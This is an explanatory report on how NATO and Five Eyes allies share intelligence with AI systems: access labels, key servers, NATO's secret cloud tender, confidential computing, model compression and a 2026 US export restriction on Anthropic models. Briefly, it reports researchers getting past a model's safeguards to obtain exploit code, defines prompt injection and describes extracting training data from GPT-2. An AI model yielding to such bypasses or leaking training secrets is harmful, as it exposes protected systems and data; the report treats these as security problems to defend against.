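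Working habits reinforce the difference between the Five Eyes and NATO. Five Eyes agencies post staff to one another's offices and divide up much of the work, so an analyst in Canberra may know the American who wrote a report. NATO's intelligence staff rely more on what the 32 member governments choose to send them, often as finished assessments.

The Five Eyes' defence intelligence agencies share a top-secret network known as Stone Ghost, while NATO has its own classified networks. Before a report moves from Stone Ghost to a NATO network, someone has to check that NATO is allowed to have it. Wide access within a trusted group also carries risk. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer with access to Stone Ghost, sold secrets to Russia for more than four years before his arrest in January 2012.

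Suppose the Five Eyes intercept a radio call that orders a tank battalion to a river crossing. Australian analysts may be able to listen to the recording, while Germany may receive a one-sentence warning that a battalion will probably reach the crossing by dawn. That is enough to alert a brigade, but German analysts cannot check the translation, search older recordings for the same voice or train their own software on the call. They may also get the warning later, after someone has removed the details that would show how the Five Eyes intercepted the call.

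An ally outside the Five Eyes can still get some shared intelligence. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, described a wider group of 14 countries, including Germany, whose signals intelligence agencies cooperate on selected subjects. Governments also make bilateral deals. These arrangements cover less than the Five Eyes does, so an ally that depends on them has less data for AI.

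### Partners that have held intelligence back since 2025

In March 2025 the United States stopped giving intelligence to Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to enter peace talks. The Financial Times reported that Washington also barred its allies from passing on American intelligence, which shows how far originator control can reach. The American satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a service that supplied commercial images.

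Ukraine belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes, but even members can be denied intelligence. CBS News reported that in July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, ordered American agencies not to share intelligence about the Russia–Ukraine peace negotiations with foreign governments, including the other four Five Eyes countries.

Allies have also withheld information from the United States. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they now decided case by case what to share with American agencies and sometimes withheld information. CNN reported the next month that Britain had stopped supplying intelligence on suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because British officials believed American strikes on such boats broke international law. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, denied the report.

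The Ukrainian case is the best documented, because American officials confirmed it at the time, while the British one rests on anonymous sources. None of these cases shows that sharing has declined overall, and in November 2025 NATO announced that allies had never shared intelligence faster or on more topics. A government can share more intelligence on most subjects and still withhold it on one, or object to a single use. Access systems therefore have to work for allies that trust one another in general but not on every subject or for every purpose.

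### How a label controls access

Older systems mostly protect secrets by controlling who gets onto the network. Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke of NATO's Maven task force told AFCEA that in such a "walled garden", anyone past the wall can reach everything. Data-centric security instead attaches protection to each item, so it still applies after someone copies the item to another system.

Suppose Norway takes a satellite picture of a forest clearing, classifies it Secret, and wants only Norwegians, Danes and Germans to see it. Norway's software first writes a label in the computer-readable format of NATO's STANAG 4774. The label gives the security policy that applies, such as NATO's or Norway's, the classification, and any further categories, such as the countries that may receive the picture.

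Next the software binds the label to the picture, using a method from a companion standard, STANAG 4778. In cryptographic binding, the software computes a digest, a short number that changes if anyone alters the picture or the label, and signs it with Norway's secret key. If someone later adds Spain to the list, the digest no longer matches and the receiving system can reject the file.

A signature exposes tampering but does not hide the picture, so the software also encrypts the picture. The Five Eyes militaries share a format for this, the Zero Trust Data Format, which their joint communications board describes in Allied Communications Publication 240. "Zero trust" means the system checks every request, even one from inside its own network. The format keeps the encrypted picture with its access rules and the key that unlocks it. A second layer of encryption protects that key, so only an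 authorised key server can recover it.

When a Danish analyst tries to open the file, the analyst's software contacts the key server, which Norway can run itself. The server applies a rule of this kind:

access = (nationality is on the release list) and (clearance ≥ classification) and (purpose is permitted)

If all three conditions hold, the server releases the key, usually 32 bytes long, and records the request. If Norway later decides to stop sharing the file, the server can refuse the next request, no matter where copies of it are.

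Norway still has to trust Denmark's records, because Denmark vouches for the analyst's nationality and clearance. AFCEA counts 33 bodies to connect across the alliance, the 32 members and NATO itself, and a careless personnel office in any one of them could give the wrong person access to everyone's files. Purpose is the hardest condition to check. The server can identify which application sent the request, which is how NATO's Maven keeps an image tagged "not for targeting" out of its targeting tools. However, it cannot monitor what the analyst does with the picture afterwards.

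Encryption also cannot stop someone from photographing the screen, or correct a label that was wrong from the start. If jamming cuts the analyst off from the key server, the analyst cannot open the picture when it may be needed most. Units can store keys before a mission, but Norway then cannot withdraw access until they reconnect.

### When three sources become one summary

These checks work well for a single picture. They become much more restrictive when AI combines material from several countries.

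In a hypothetical alliance of five countries, A to E, country D supplies a radar track that A, B, C and D may see. It shows a vehicle stopping at a barn. C supplies a satellite picture that A, B and C may see, and it shows that the vehicle is a missile launcher. E supplies an intercepted call that A, B and E may hear, in which the crew says it will leave at dusk. An AI system merges the three into one sentence: a missile launcher is at the barn and will leave at dusk.

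Anyone who reads that sentence learns something from every source, so a reader must be on all three lists:

{A, B, C, D} ∩ {A, B, C} ∩ {A, B, E} = {A, B}

C, D and E supplied all the information in the summary, but none of them may read it. A and B may read all of it. The summary also takes the highest classification of its sources.

Leaving something out can widen the audience again:

| Sources in the summary | Who may read it | What they learn |
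|---|---|---|
| Radar, picture and intercept | A, B | A launcher is at the barn and will leave at dusk |
| Radar and picture | A, B, C | A launcher is at the barn |
| Radar | A, B, C, D | A vehicle is at the barn |
| Intercept | A, B, E | A crew plans to leave at dusk |

Software could write all four versions in seconds. But the allies would then plan with different information about the same barn, and D might send a patrol towards it without knowing about the missiles. E could instead approve a sentence for everyone that gives the departure time without revealing that it came from an intercept. Before approving it, E would have to judge whether the enemy could work out the source anyway.

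The audience shrinks further as the number of sources grows, and AI can use far more sources than a human analyst. If each source is open to nine members in ten and the exclusions are unrelated, a given member would be allowed to read about 35 percent of summaries that draw on ten sources (0.9¹⁰), 12 percent of those that draw on twenty, and 0.5 percent of those that draw on fifty. In practice the audience should shrink more slowly, because governments tend to leave out the same few countries. If every restricted source excluded the same three members, adding more such sources would exclude no one else.

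A headquarters can avoid much of this problem by choosing its audience first. If all five allies must act on a summary, the headquarters can limit the software's search to material that all five may see. The summary may be less complete, but every ally can use it. The software can then identify which extra report would improve the summary most, so an officer knows which originator to call.

### Summaries, inferences and models that remember

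The barn example assumes everyone knows which sources went into the summary. When a human analyst writes a summary, the analyst's agency is its originator and can list the reports behind it. A language model may read forty reports to produce four sentences, and engineers have no fully reliable way to tell which of the forty shaped them. Applying the restrictions of all forty is the safe choice, but it may leave almost no one allowed to read the summary. Applying only the restrictions of the reports the model cites lets more people read it, but the model may have used a report without citing it.

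Before large language models became common, Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2019) noted in *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* that when people turn data into something new, the original terms of use can easily become "detached" from it. Their remedy borrows from manufacturing, where a factory records which batch of bolts went into each machine. A similar record for data would let users trace a product back to its sources, and a source forward to every product that contains it.

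An alliance needs both. If E discovers that the intercepted call was a deception, it has to find every summary, plan and retrained model that relied on it. Barclay and colleagues developed their design using a system that classified London traffic from public camera images, where mistakes did little harm and no source needed protection. They also proposed keeping the record on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. This could suit partners with no common institution, but NATO has one, so a signed log that several members can inspect might be simpler.

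AI can also work out secrets from pieces of data that are harmless on their own. Suppose an ally releases 500 radar detections and removes the radar's position from each. If all 500 lie within 40 kilometres of one hill, anyone who maps them can guess the radar's position and range. In 2018, a map of exercise routes published by the fitness company Strava similarly showed the outlines of military bases, because soldiers had recorded their runs.

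A label check does not catch this, because the user has permission to see every item. Lubecke warned in the AFCEA interview that running large language models over big data sets without safeguards could compromise countries' control of their data. A government can classify a collection more highly than its parts, limit how much one user may retrieve, or have someone review unusual searches, but each safeguard also hinders honest analysts looking for patterns.

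Models trained on secret data may also reveal it. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that they could recover more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early language model, by prompting it and checking its output. Some passages contained people's names and contact details. If an alliance trains a model on both Five Eyes and NATO material, a NATO user might extract a Five Eyes secret without opening a restricted file. Under the rule from the barn example, only countries cleared for all the training data should use such a model. If it was trained on thousands of documents, that may be only one country.

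The usual way round this is to train the model only on material that every user may see, which keeps secrets out of its parameters. When somebody asks a question, the system first checks which documents that person may read, then searches only those and passes the results to the model. A Briton and a German may therefore get different answers to the same question, but neither answer should draw on documents its reader may not see. The system must also avoid reusing the Briton's stored answer for the German. The model will have learned less about the subject than one trained on the secrets.

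### NATO's data mesh trial

In September 2025, NATO tested a catalogue with built-in access rules at REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger, two maritime exercises off the Portuguese coast. *Maritime Resource Enablers*, from NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE), calls it a data mesh, in which producers publish their own data instead of handing everything to a central database. The trial followed a new data strategy that the North Atlantic Council approved in February 2025. The strategy aims to make NATO a "data-centric organisation", a phrase quoted in Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025).

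A team that holds sonar readings, for example, publishes a catalogue entry that describes them and gives their classification level. Others can find the entry and request access. Identity and authorisation services apply the same rules to every request, so the owner keeps control without answering each one by hand.

More than 150 users and more than 100 capabilities took part, and they published, found and obtained hundreds of data products. CMRE concludes that the mesh was a practical way to share data under agreed rules in a complicated multinational setting. The trial also produced patterns that later systems can reuse, such as ways to describe data and record where it came from.

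These results support the view that the mechanism works and that people will use it. They are weaker evidence that it can protect secrets, because the pilot phase focused on public and unclassified data, where a wrong decision does little damage. An intelligence agency would want to know how many forbidden requests the system allowed, how many legitimate ones it refused, and what happened when someone tried to cheat it. At higher classification levels, even the catalogue can give away secrets. An entry for submarine recordings from a particular fjord on a particular day shows that somebody was listening there, so some users should not see the entry at all.

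### Exceptions and workarounds

In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, told a conference in Colorado that commercial data reaches the alliance "mostly through exceptions and workarounds, not designed pathways", according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026). This data includes satellite pictures that governments buy from companies, which are usually less sensitive than pictures from spy satellites. If NATO still handles the commercial pictures case by case, it is unlikely to have simpler rules for more sensitive material.

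Lynch calls for new data-use policies, classification guides, contract frameworks and rules on releasability, and describes this as "unglamorous work". Lynch thinks AI makes the work harder because allies must also ask whose model produced an analysis, what data the model was trained on, what assumptions are built into it and what confidence threshold it uses for reporting. Some members, including the United States, already use AI to analyse overhead images, while others are still considering basic questions about the technology.

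*Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026) reports a proposal for a single AI model and interface that commercial and national partners across NATO would all use. A common model would make it easy to tell whose model produced a result, and analysts would need to learn only one set of weaknesses. But every ally would repeat the same mistakes, as Alder's partners might in the earlier border example. The allies would also have to agree on who trains the model and on what data. If they instead used a common format to describe their models, training data and known errors, they could answer most of Lynch's questions and keep different models.

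Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's Allied Command Transformation, told Euronews in February 2025 that forces in Ukraine have to adapt at speed, or "you die". But the same report notes that much military data is classified and that a country's own data cannot be shared at will. Lynch was fairly optimistic that NATO can reconcile speed with secrecy. The alliance has written hundreds of standards before, and Lynch expects the next few years to decide whether it writes them for AI before the technology outpaces the rules.

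### Software that speeds up disclosure

In the American forces, a trained foreign disclosure officer must decide whether to approve a release that existing rules don't allow. Palantir lists "machine-assisted disclosure" as one of the six basic capabilities of the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS. CSET found that such software helps manage complicated disclosure guidance and gather the relevant information.

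Much of this work can be automated. Software can read the markings on each paragraph, look up the current rules for the intended recipient, flag passages that conflict with them and draft a version without those passages. It can also detect when another office has recently released nearly the same information. A person doing this by hand may have to consult several documents and the coalition's spreadsheets of national caveats.

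The officer still has to judge what the rules leave open. Under American policy, a release must benefit the United States, and the officer must consider whether the recipient will protect the information properly. The officer cannot settle either point from the document under review. The officer also has to consider whether a sentence that looks harmless would reveal its source to someone who knows the region, and whether to ask another country to relax its restrictions. If Britain objects to the use of its reports for a certain kind of strike, software can apply that objection consistently, but only the British government can lift it.

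Mistakes in the two directions have very different costs. A wrongful release may expose an agent or show an enemy which radio to stop using, and nobody can take it back. A wrongful refusal is easier to correct but harder to notice, because the ally that drove into an ambush may never learn that a warning existed. Let p be the probability that releasing a document would be a mistake, L the harm if it is, and W the harm from withholding a document that the ally should have had. Releasing it is the better choice when:

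p × L < (1 − p) × W, or p < W ÷ (W + L)

If a wrongful release does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the officer should release only when p, the probability that the release is wrongful, is below 1 percent. During an attack, when people could die within the hour for lack of a warning, a wrongful release might be only four times as harmful, and the limit rises to 20 percent. Software can estimate p, perhaps badly, but the harms L and W depend on the source, the ally and the circumstances that day. A commander or disclosure officer should set L and W, and change them when the situation changes.

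Invented but plausible figures illustrate the effect on staffing. Suppose a headquarters must check 10,000 documents in a day, and 500 of them must not go to a certain ally. At two minutes each, officers would need about 333 hours to read them all. Software that catches 99 percent of the forbidden documents and wrongly stops 3 percent of the others would hold back 780. Officers could review those in 26 hours and release the 285 stopped by mistake.

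However, the software has already released five forbidden documents. Spot checks would not help much, because a random sample of 500 from the 9,220 it released has about a 76 percent chance of containing none of the five. A better safeguard is to keep the most sensitive material, such as anything that could identify an agent, out of automatic release. Governments should also test the software on old decisions with known correct answers, and measure how often their own officers get them wrong. Tired people reading thousands of documents make mistakes too, and without that comparison nobody can tell whether officers would have made more or fewer than five errors.

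## Supplying computing power: shared clouds, national servers and small models

After a disclosure officer releases a report to an ally, the ally still needs a computer that is authorized to hold the report and can run a model on it. A member with few chips of its own can use a classified cloud the alliance provides. It can also buy a server and run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can use it. It can put a small model on laptops, vehicles and drones for troops in the field.

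### NATO's request for a secret cloud

In June 2026 NATO asked companies to build prototypes of a cloud for information classified up to and including NATO SECRET. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Request for Proposal RFP-ACT-SACT-26-54 Secure Cloud Service* divides the work into two contracts, Lot 1 for a physically isolated cloud and Lot 2 for a commercial cloud in which encryption protects the data even from the company that owns the machines.

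Both prototypes are small, each serving 50 users at a time at one headquarters in North America and one in Europe, over links of up to 10 gigabits a second. The servers must be spread across at least four sites in three NATO countries. Users log in with a smart card or physical security key and work on a virtual desktop, so no classified data stays on their laptops. NATO can pay to add locations, or users in groups of 100 or 500, but it does not promise national armies access, so the prototypes won't directly help a member that lacks compute.

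NATO wants to try an office workspace, generative AI, engineering tools for a surveillance programme, and maritime analysis. The maritime software needs about 264 virtual processor cores, 1.6 terabytes of memory, and up to 95 terabytes of storage, but does not yet need AI chips.

NATO first planned to award the contracts on 15 July 2026, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Notification of Procurement Opportunity* (2026). The June request moved the estimated award date to 4 September, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Request for Proposal for Secure Cloud Service (SCS)* then extended the bid deadline to 10 August. As of early December, NATO does not appear to have announced a winner. Under the June rules, bids remain valid for 120 days, so they expire on 8 December unless bidders agree to extend them. NATO had hoped to have the evidence for an accreditation decision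 by December, but the security audit can take up to six months after the award.

### What NATO requires of the AI

The contractor must deliver generative AI that runs inside the prototype, with no connection to an outside AI service. The contractor can supply an isolated version of a commercial model or give NATO the tools to train its own. The AI may draw only on documents the user is allowed to read, and its answers must cite their sources and carry a classification label. NATO also wants a filter against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to make the model misbehave or leak secrets.

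NATO Allied Command Transformation's *RFP-ACT-SACT-26-54 Secure Cloud Service* (2026) requires the system to answer a standard query in under two seconds. NATO first set this target for 100 simultaneous users, then reduced the number to 50 per lot in its July answers to bidders. It let bidders choose the length of the query and the size of the model. In the earlier example, a 70-billion-parameter model produced about 43 tokens a second for a single user, so two seconds would yield about 86 tokens, or a few sentences.

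The five acceptance criteria for the AI cover leaks, logs, speed, tampering and source references, but not whether its answers are correct. A company could therefore meet the speed target with a small, less accurate model. Bidders may also use synthetic data instead of real secrets. These choices are reasonable for a prototype meant mainly to test security and prepare applications for the cloud, but the results will be weak evidence that such a cloud helps a commander.

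### Physical isolation or a protected commercial cloud

In Lot 1, the contractor runs NATO's work on dedicated computers that are not connected to the public internet. Updates have to pass through inspection equipment that may include a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. This isolation gives attackers few ways in but delays security fixes. The contractor can add capacity only by buying and installing more machines.

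In Lot 2, NATO rents machines from a commercial provider and reaches them over a private line. The provider may have spare machines for busy periods, and NATO's scoring reflects this. A Lot 2 bid can earn 20 of its 100 technical points for scaling up. A Lot 1 bid earns no points for scaling but can earn up to 20 for isolation.

| | Lot 1: physically isolated | Lot 2: protected commercial cloud |
|---|---|---|
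| Machines | Dedicated to NATO | Part of a commercial cloud |
| Protection from the provider's staff | Clearances, access controls and guarded sites | Protected memory, plus keys that NATO holds |
| Extra capacity | New hardware | Spare machines, if the provider has any |
| Updates | Inspected transfer into the isolated network | Controlled transfer, but new code needs NATO's approval before it can receive keys |
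| Main weakness | Fixed capacity and slow maintenance | Reliance on the chip's security and on the link to NATO's keys |

The boundary between the two designs is not strict. NATO Allied Command Transformation told bidders that logical isolation, which separates networks with software and encryption, may be enough for NATO SECRET. Lot 1 bidders can also demonstrate their prototype on a cloud reachable only through private connections. But a bid that offers only logical isolation and depends on outside services earns just 5 of the 20 points for isolation.

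### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on its way across a network. To work on the data, however, a processor has to decrypt it, and somebody who controls the machine may then be able to read it from memory. Confidential computing, the method behind Lot 2, is meant to prevent this. Suppose an analyst wants a summary of a secret report:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, called an enclave, that the provider's administrators and other software cannot read. The report enters it in encrypted form.
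2. The processor computes a digest of the code in the enclave and signs it with a key tied to the chip. This proof is called attestation. It normally includes a fresh random number, so nobody can reuse an old proof.
3. NATO's key hardware, at its headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, checks the signature and compares the digest with that of the approved code. If they match, it releases a session key that only this enclave can use. The master keys stay in Norfolk.
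4. The software in the enclave decrypts the report, summarises it and encrypts the summary before it leaves.

If an employee of the cloud company changes the software so that it copies the report, the digest changes and NATO's hardware does not release the key.

NATO still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which designed the protected memory and controls the keys behind the signatures. It also has to trust the approved code, because attestation shows which program is running but not whether the program has a flaw that leaks data. And whoever manages the list of approved digests could add a malicious program's digest.

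Physical access remains a danger too. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected systems made by Intel and AMD. An outsider would struggle to attach such a device inside a guarded data centre, but the provider's staff might not, so NATO has good reason to require background checks on them.

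NATO describes confidential computing as decrypting and processing data in an enclave within the central processor, but large language models run mostly on separate AI chips. Unless these chips have their own protected memory and attestation, data becomes readable when it reaches them. Nvidia has offered both features since its H100 generation, but NATO does not specify how bidders should protect data at this step.

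Confidential computing also does not keep the service running. The provider can still switch off the machines, and a broken link to Norfolk prevents new enclaves from getting keys. Even when the link works, a request from Frankfurt and its answer need at least 67 milliseconds in optical fibre, because Norfolk is about 6,700 kilometres away. Fetching separate keys for 1,000 documents, one after another, would add more than a minute. NATO plans to test this kind of delay.

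### Google's isolated cloud and Amazon's approval

NATO has already bought a smaller isolated cloud. On 24 November 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced a contract to supply one to the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where NATO and Ukrainian staff study the war with Russia. Google says it is for "classified workloads" but did not name the classification level. Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* reports that the isolated product includes translation and Google's Gemini models, though perhaps not every feature of the internet version. The exact price is not public. JATEC will have at most 74 staff, so the contract adds little capacity for the alliance as a whole.

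The approval Amazon received in September 2026 covers all member countries, but only at the NATO RESTRICTED level. *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it followed an evaluation by Spain's CCN, the national authority for cryptographic security. RESTRICTED is NATO's lowest classification level, two below SECRET, although *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval* (Kelly, 2026) describes the data as "highly sensitive". An ally could use the approved services for data such as RESTRICTED supply records, but this approval doesn't let it upload SECRET target reports.

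The approval may still save smaller members some work if they can rely on Spain's evaluation. RUSI, a British defence think tank quoted by Breaking Defense, found that conflicting rules make the compliance burden of cloud projects "incredibly high" and that NATO members disagree about what makes a cloud "sovereign". Hill (2026) reports in *Nato struggle to keep up with allies’ cloud adoption* that a Romanian commander has said NATO is behind some of its members in adopting the cloud. Britain's defence ministry made a similar deal with Google months before NATO did, according to Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato*.

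More cloud capacity doesn't necessarily mean more capacity for AI. NATO is also building a Protected Business Network, under a seven-year contract worth about €200 million with Accenture and Italy's Leonardo, according to The Next Web's *NATO taps Accenture and Leonardo to build a €200M secure cloud backbone*. To supply that network, NATO's communications agency (NCIA) plans a marketplace of commercial cloud services. NCIA's *Notification of Procurement Opportunity* (2026) estimates that the number of applications will grow from 21 to 120. The draft purchase list has 2,200 ordinary virtual machines but no AI chips, although NCIA notes that the list is incomplete.

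### Shrinking a model for a national server

A national server gives an ally more control over its data and models. The main technical constraint is memory:

memory for parameters in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Bits per parameter | Memory for 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB |
| 8 | 70 GB |
| 4 | 35 GB |

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. In a common design with 70 billion parameters, this takes about 0.33 megabytes per token. Fifty users with 3,000 tokens each would need about 49 gigabytes, and a single document of 100,000 tokens would need 33 gigabytes, almost as much as the 4-bit model. At 16 bits, the model and the working memory for those 50 users take up 189 gigabytes, which fits on three chips with 80 gigabytes each and easily on a server with eight.

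Engineers reduce the number of bits through quantisation, which replaces precise numbers with rounded ones. Four bits can represent 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. If the software multiplies these by a scale of 0.1, it stores a parameter of 0.234 as 2 and reads it back as 0.2. One unusually large parameter can make the rounding too coarse. A parameter of 7, for example, would require a scale of 1, which would round 0.234 to zero. The software therefore gives each small group of parameters its own scale. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 64 parameters increases the 35 gigabytes to about 37.

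How much accuracy a model loses when compressed depends on the task. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtic et al., 2024) tested compressed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. One 8-bit format lost almost no accuracy, another lost 1 to 3 percent, and 4-bit versions came close to the 8-bit ones. But standard tests can understate the loss. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio et al., 2024) found that performance in Japanese dropped by an average of 1.7 percent on automatic tests, but by 16 percent when human evaluators used realistic prompts. An alliance that needs translation should therefore have native speakers check the compressed model before troops rely on it.

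Distillation goes further by training a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The teacher might give a pictured vehicle a 70 percent probability of being a launcher, 25 percent of being a lorry and 5 percent of being a tractor. The student learns to reproduce all three probabilities, so it learns more than it would from the correct label alone, for example that this launcher looks rather like a lorry. A student language model can learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next token or from its written answers.

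A country with one server can use a large "teacher" model to train a small "student" model for its own field units. Suppose a teacher with 70 billion parameters processes a billion tokens and a student with 3 billion parameters trains on the results. By the earlier estimates, this takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 18 hours on eight chips. The student will usually do worse than the teacher on rare facts and long problems, and it may copy the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher was trained on secret data, the student may also reveal some of it, so a captured laptop could expose more than the files stored on it.

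### Choosing between a cloud, a server and field equipment

| | Shared classified cloud | National server with an open-weight model | Small model in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best use | Large planning jobs and data that several allies may see | National secrets and everyday staff work | Translation, object detection and short questions |
| What the member needs | Permission, terminals and a reliable link | Chips, power, engineers and national accreditation | Laptops or small processors, and a way to deliver updates |
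| If the link fails | Users lose access | Works within the country's own network | Keeps working |
| Limit in a crisis | Other users' demand | The server's fixed capacity | Weaker answers and battery life |

A larger field computer can cover part of the gap between a laptop and a server. One with 64 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 200 gigabytes a second could run the 35-gigabyte model at about six tokens a second, close to reading speed. That would be enough for one officer in a command vehicle but too slow for a busy headquarters.

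An ally with little money should probably start with field models and one national server, because these keep working when it loses access to the shared cloud. It can then use the cloud for jobs too large for its own machines. NATO's maritime requirements similarly state that ships must be able to store data locally and synchronise it fully after a 24-hour communications blackout.

### Who pays and who gets priority in a crisis

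NATO plans to pay for the secret cloud from common funding, to which all members contribute under an agreed formula. In April it estimated the cost at €5 million per lot per year, or €20 million for both lots over two years. With 50 users per lot, that is €100,000 per user per year, but this figure is a poor guide to the price of a full service because much of the money pays for setting up and testing the prototype. NATO later added an optional third year, but did not confirm the new total when a bidder asked whether it was €30 million. Members pay for their own national servers and field equipment.

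The fixed price covers only basic use, and bidders must quote separately for additional use. NATO can also ask for extra services at short notice, but these may add at most 50 percent to the contract's value. The two sides must first agree a price and amend the contract, which could take too long in a war.

The contractor may also have trouble getting the hardware. One bidder reported that shortages had made prices so volatile that manufacturers would guarantee their quotes for only seven days. The bidder asked whether the contract would have a rating under the US Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which puts rated orders ahead of ordinary commercial ones. NATO Allied Command Transformation said it would not.

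There appears to be no public rule for dividing shared computing power among allies when demand exceeds supply. NATO's June request and July answers contain none, although one may exist in classified plans. The closest requirement is that urgent maritime messages, such as torpedo warnings, must go before routine traffic when bandwidth is short.

The rule for dividing a shared cloud could matter as much as the cloud's size. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three allies in the earlier example, share 100 chips. Alder pays 70 percent of the cost, Birch 20 and Cedar 10. In a crisis they ask for 80, 40 and 30 chips. Of these, Alder needs 20, Birch 15 and Cedar 25 for urgent warnings of attack.

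| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to payments | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| In proportion to requests | 53 | 27 | 20 |
| Equal shares, with unused chips passed on | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Urgent warnings first, then in proportion to remaining requests | 47 | 26 | 27 |

Dividing the chips according to what each member pays gives Alder a reason to fund the system but leaves Cedar unable to process most of its warnings. Dividing them according to what each member requests encourages everyone to exaggerate their needs. Equal shares protect Cedar, but Alder may then prefer to spend its money on a national cloud. Putting urgent work first probably saves the most lives, provided somebody can decide quickly what counts as urgent.

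Thirty-two governments can't negotiate that by consensus during an attack. They could agree the order of tasks in advance and let a NATO commander apply it, much as they gave commanders more authority when the expected warning of a Soviet attack grew shorter. Each member could also have a guaranteed minimum of computing power, while large planning jobs pause whenever urgent work needs their chips. Allies would need to practise this in exercises, because a government may accept such a rule on paper and still object when the system pauses that government's work to help a neighbour.

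## Preparing for loss of access to American models and software

An ally with a guaranteed share of a common cloud can still lose access to the model that runs on it. In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from using two of the most capable American models for 18 days. That year the Pentagon also rejected the company that makes those models and had to remove the company's software from American systems.

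### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Through this programme, Anthropic gives selected organisations models that are unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they can fix flaws in their systems before attackers find them.

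Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Lutnick forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

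Lutnick only required a licence for foreigners, although press reports often describe this as an order to shut the models down. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality. Its other models kept working. Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) wrongly dates the announcement a day later.

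On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable stayed until 30 June, when Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned to the public worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic wrote that day that it had restored access to both models, but its fuller account shows that Mythos had returned only to a set of American organisations. The company was still negotiating with the government about its other partners.

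The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. The administration says Anthropic failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. Anthropic says the technique exposed only routine abilities, because every other model it tested could write the same exploit code. Each side has an interest in defending its own account, and Lutnick's first letter gave no details of the danger. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

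### Which allies lost access

Lutnick's order made no exception for NATO or the Five Eyes. British government testers had helped examine Fable's safeguards before its release, but British officials still needed the same licence as anyone else outside the United States. The exemptions of 26 June depended more on a person's employer than on their country's alliances. A Canadian working for a listed American company could use Mythos again, but a Canadian government agency could not unless it was on the list.

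The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access that Anthropic had just promised it. Two American companies, the industrial security firm Dragos and the network supplier Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had given to roughly 200 organisations. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that nobody outside Anthropic knew how it was deciding who kept access to the preview. One likely reason the preview stayed available is that the controls applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

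The EU was still asking for Mythos in early July. In the meantime it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. However, a second American supplier is only a partial safeguard. In late June, OpenAI limited its newer GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request, so Washington was restricting the newest models of two leading developers at once.

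The legal argument behind the order could matter more to allies than the order's duration. The Commerce Department had long told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if no code or technical information was transferred, but the June letter treated such use as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, calls the step unprecedented and notes that Congress was considering a bill to grant this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the department's reading stands, the department could restrict other hosted American AI services in the same way.

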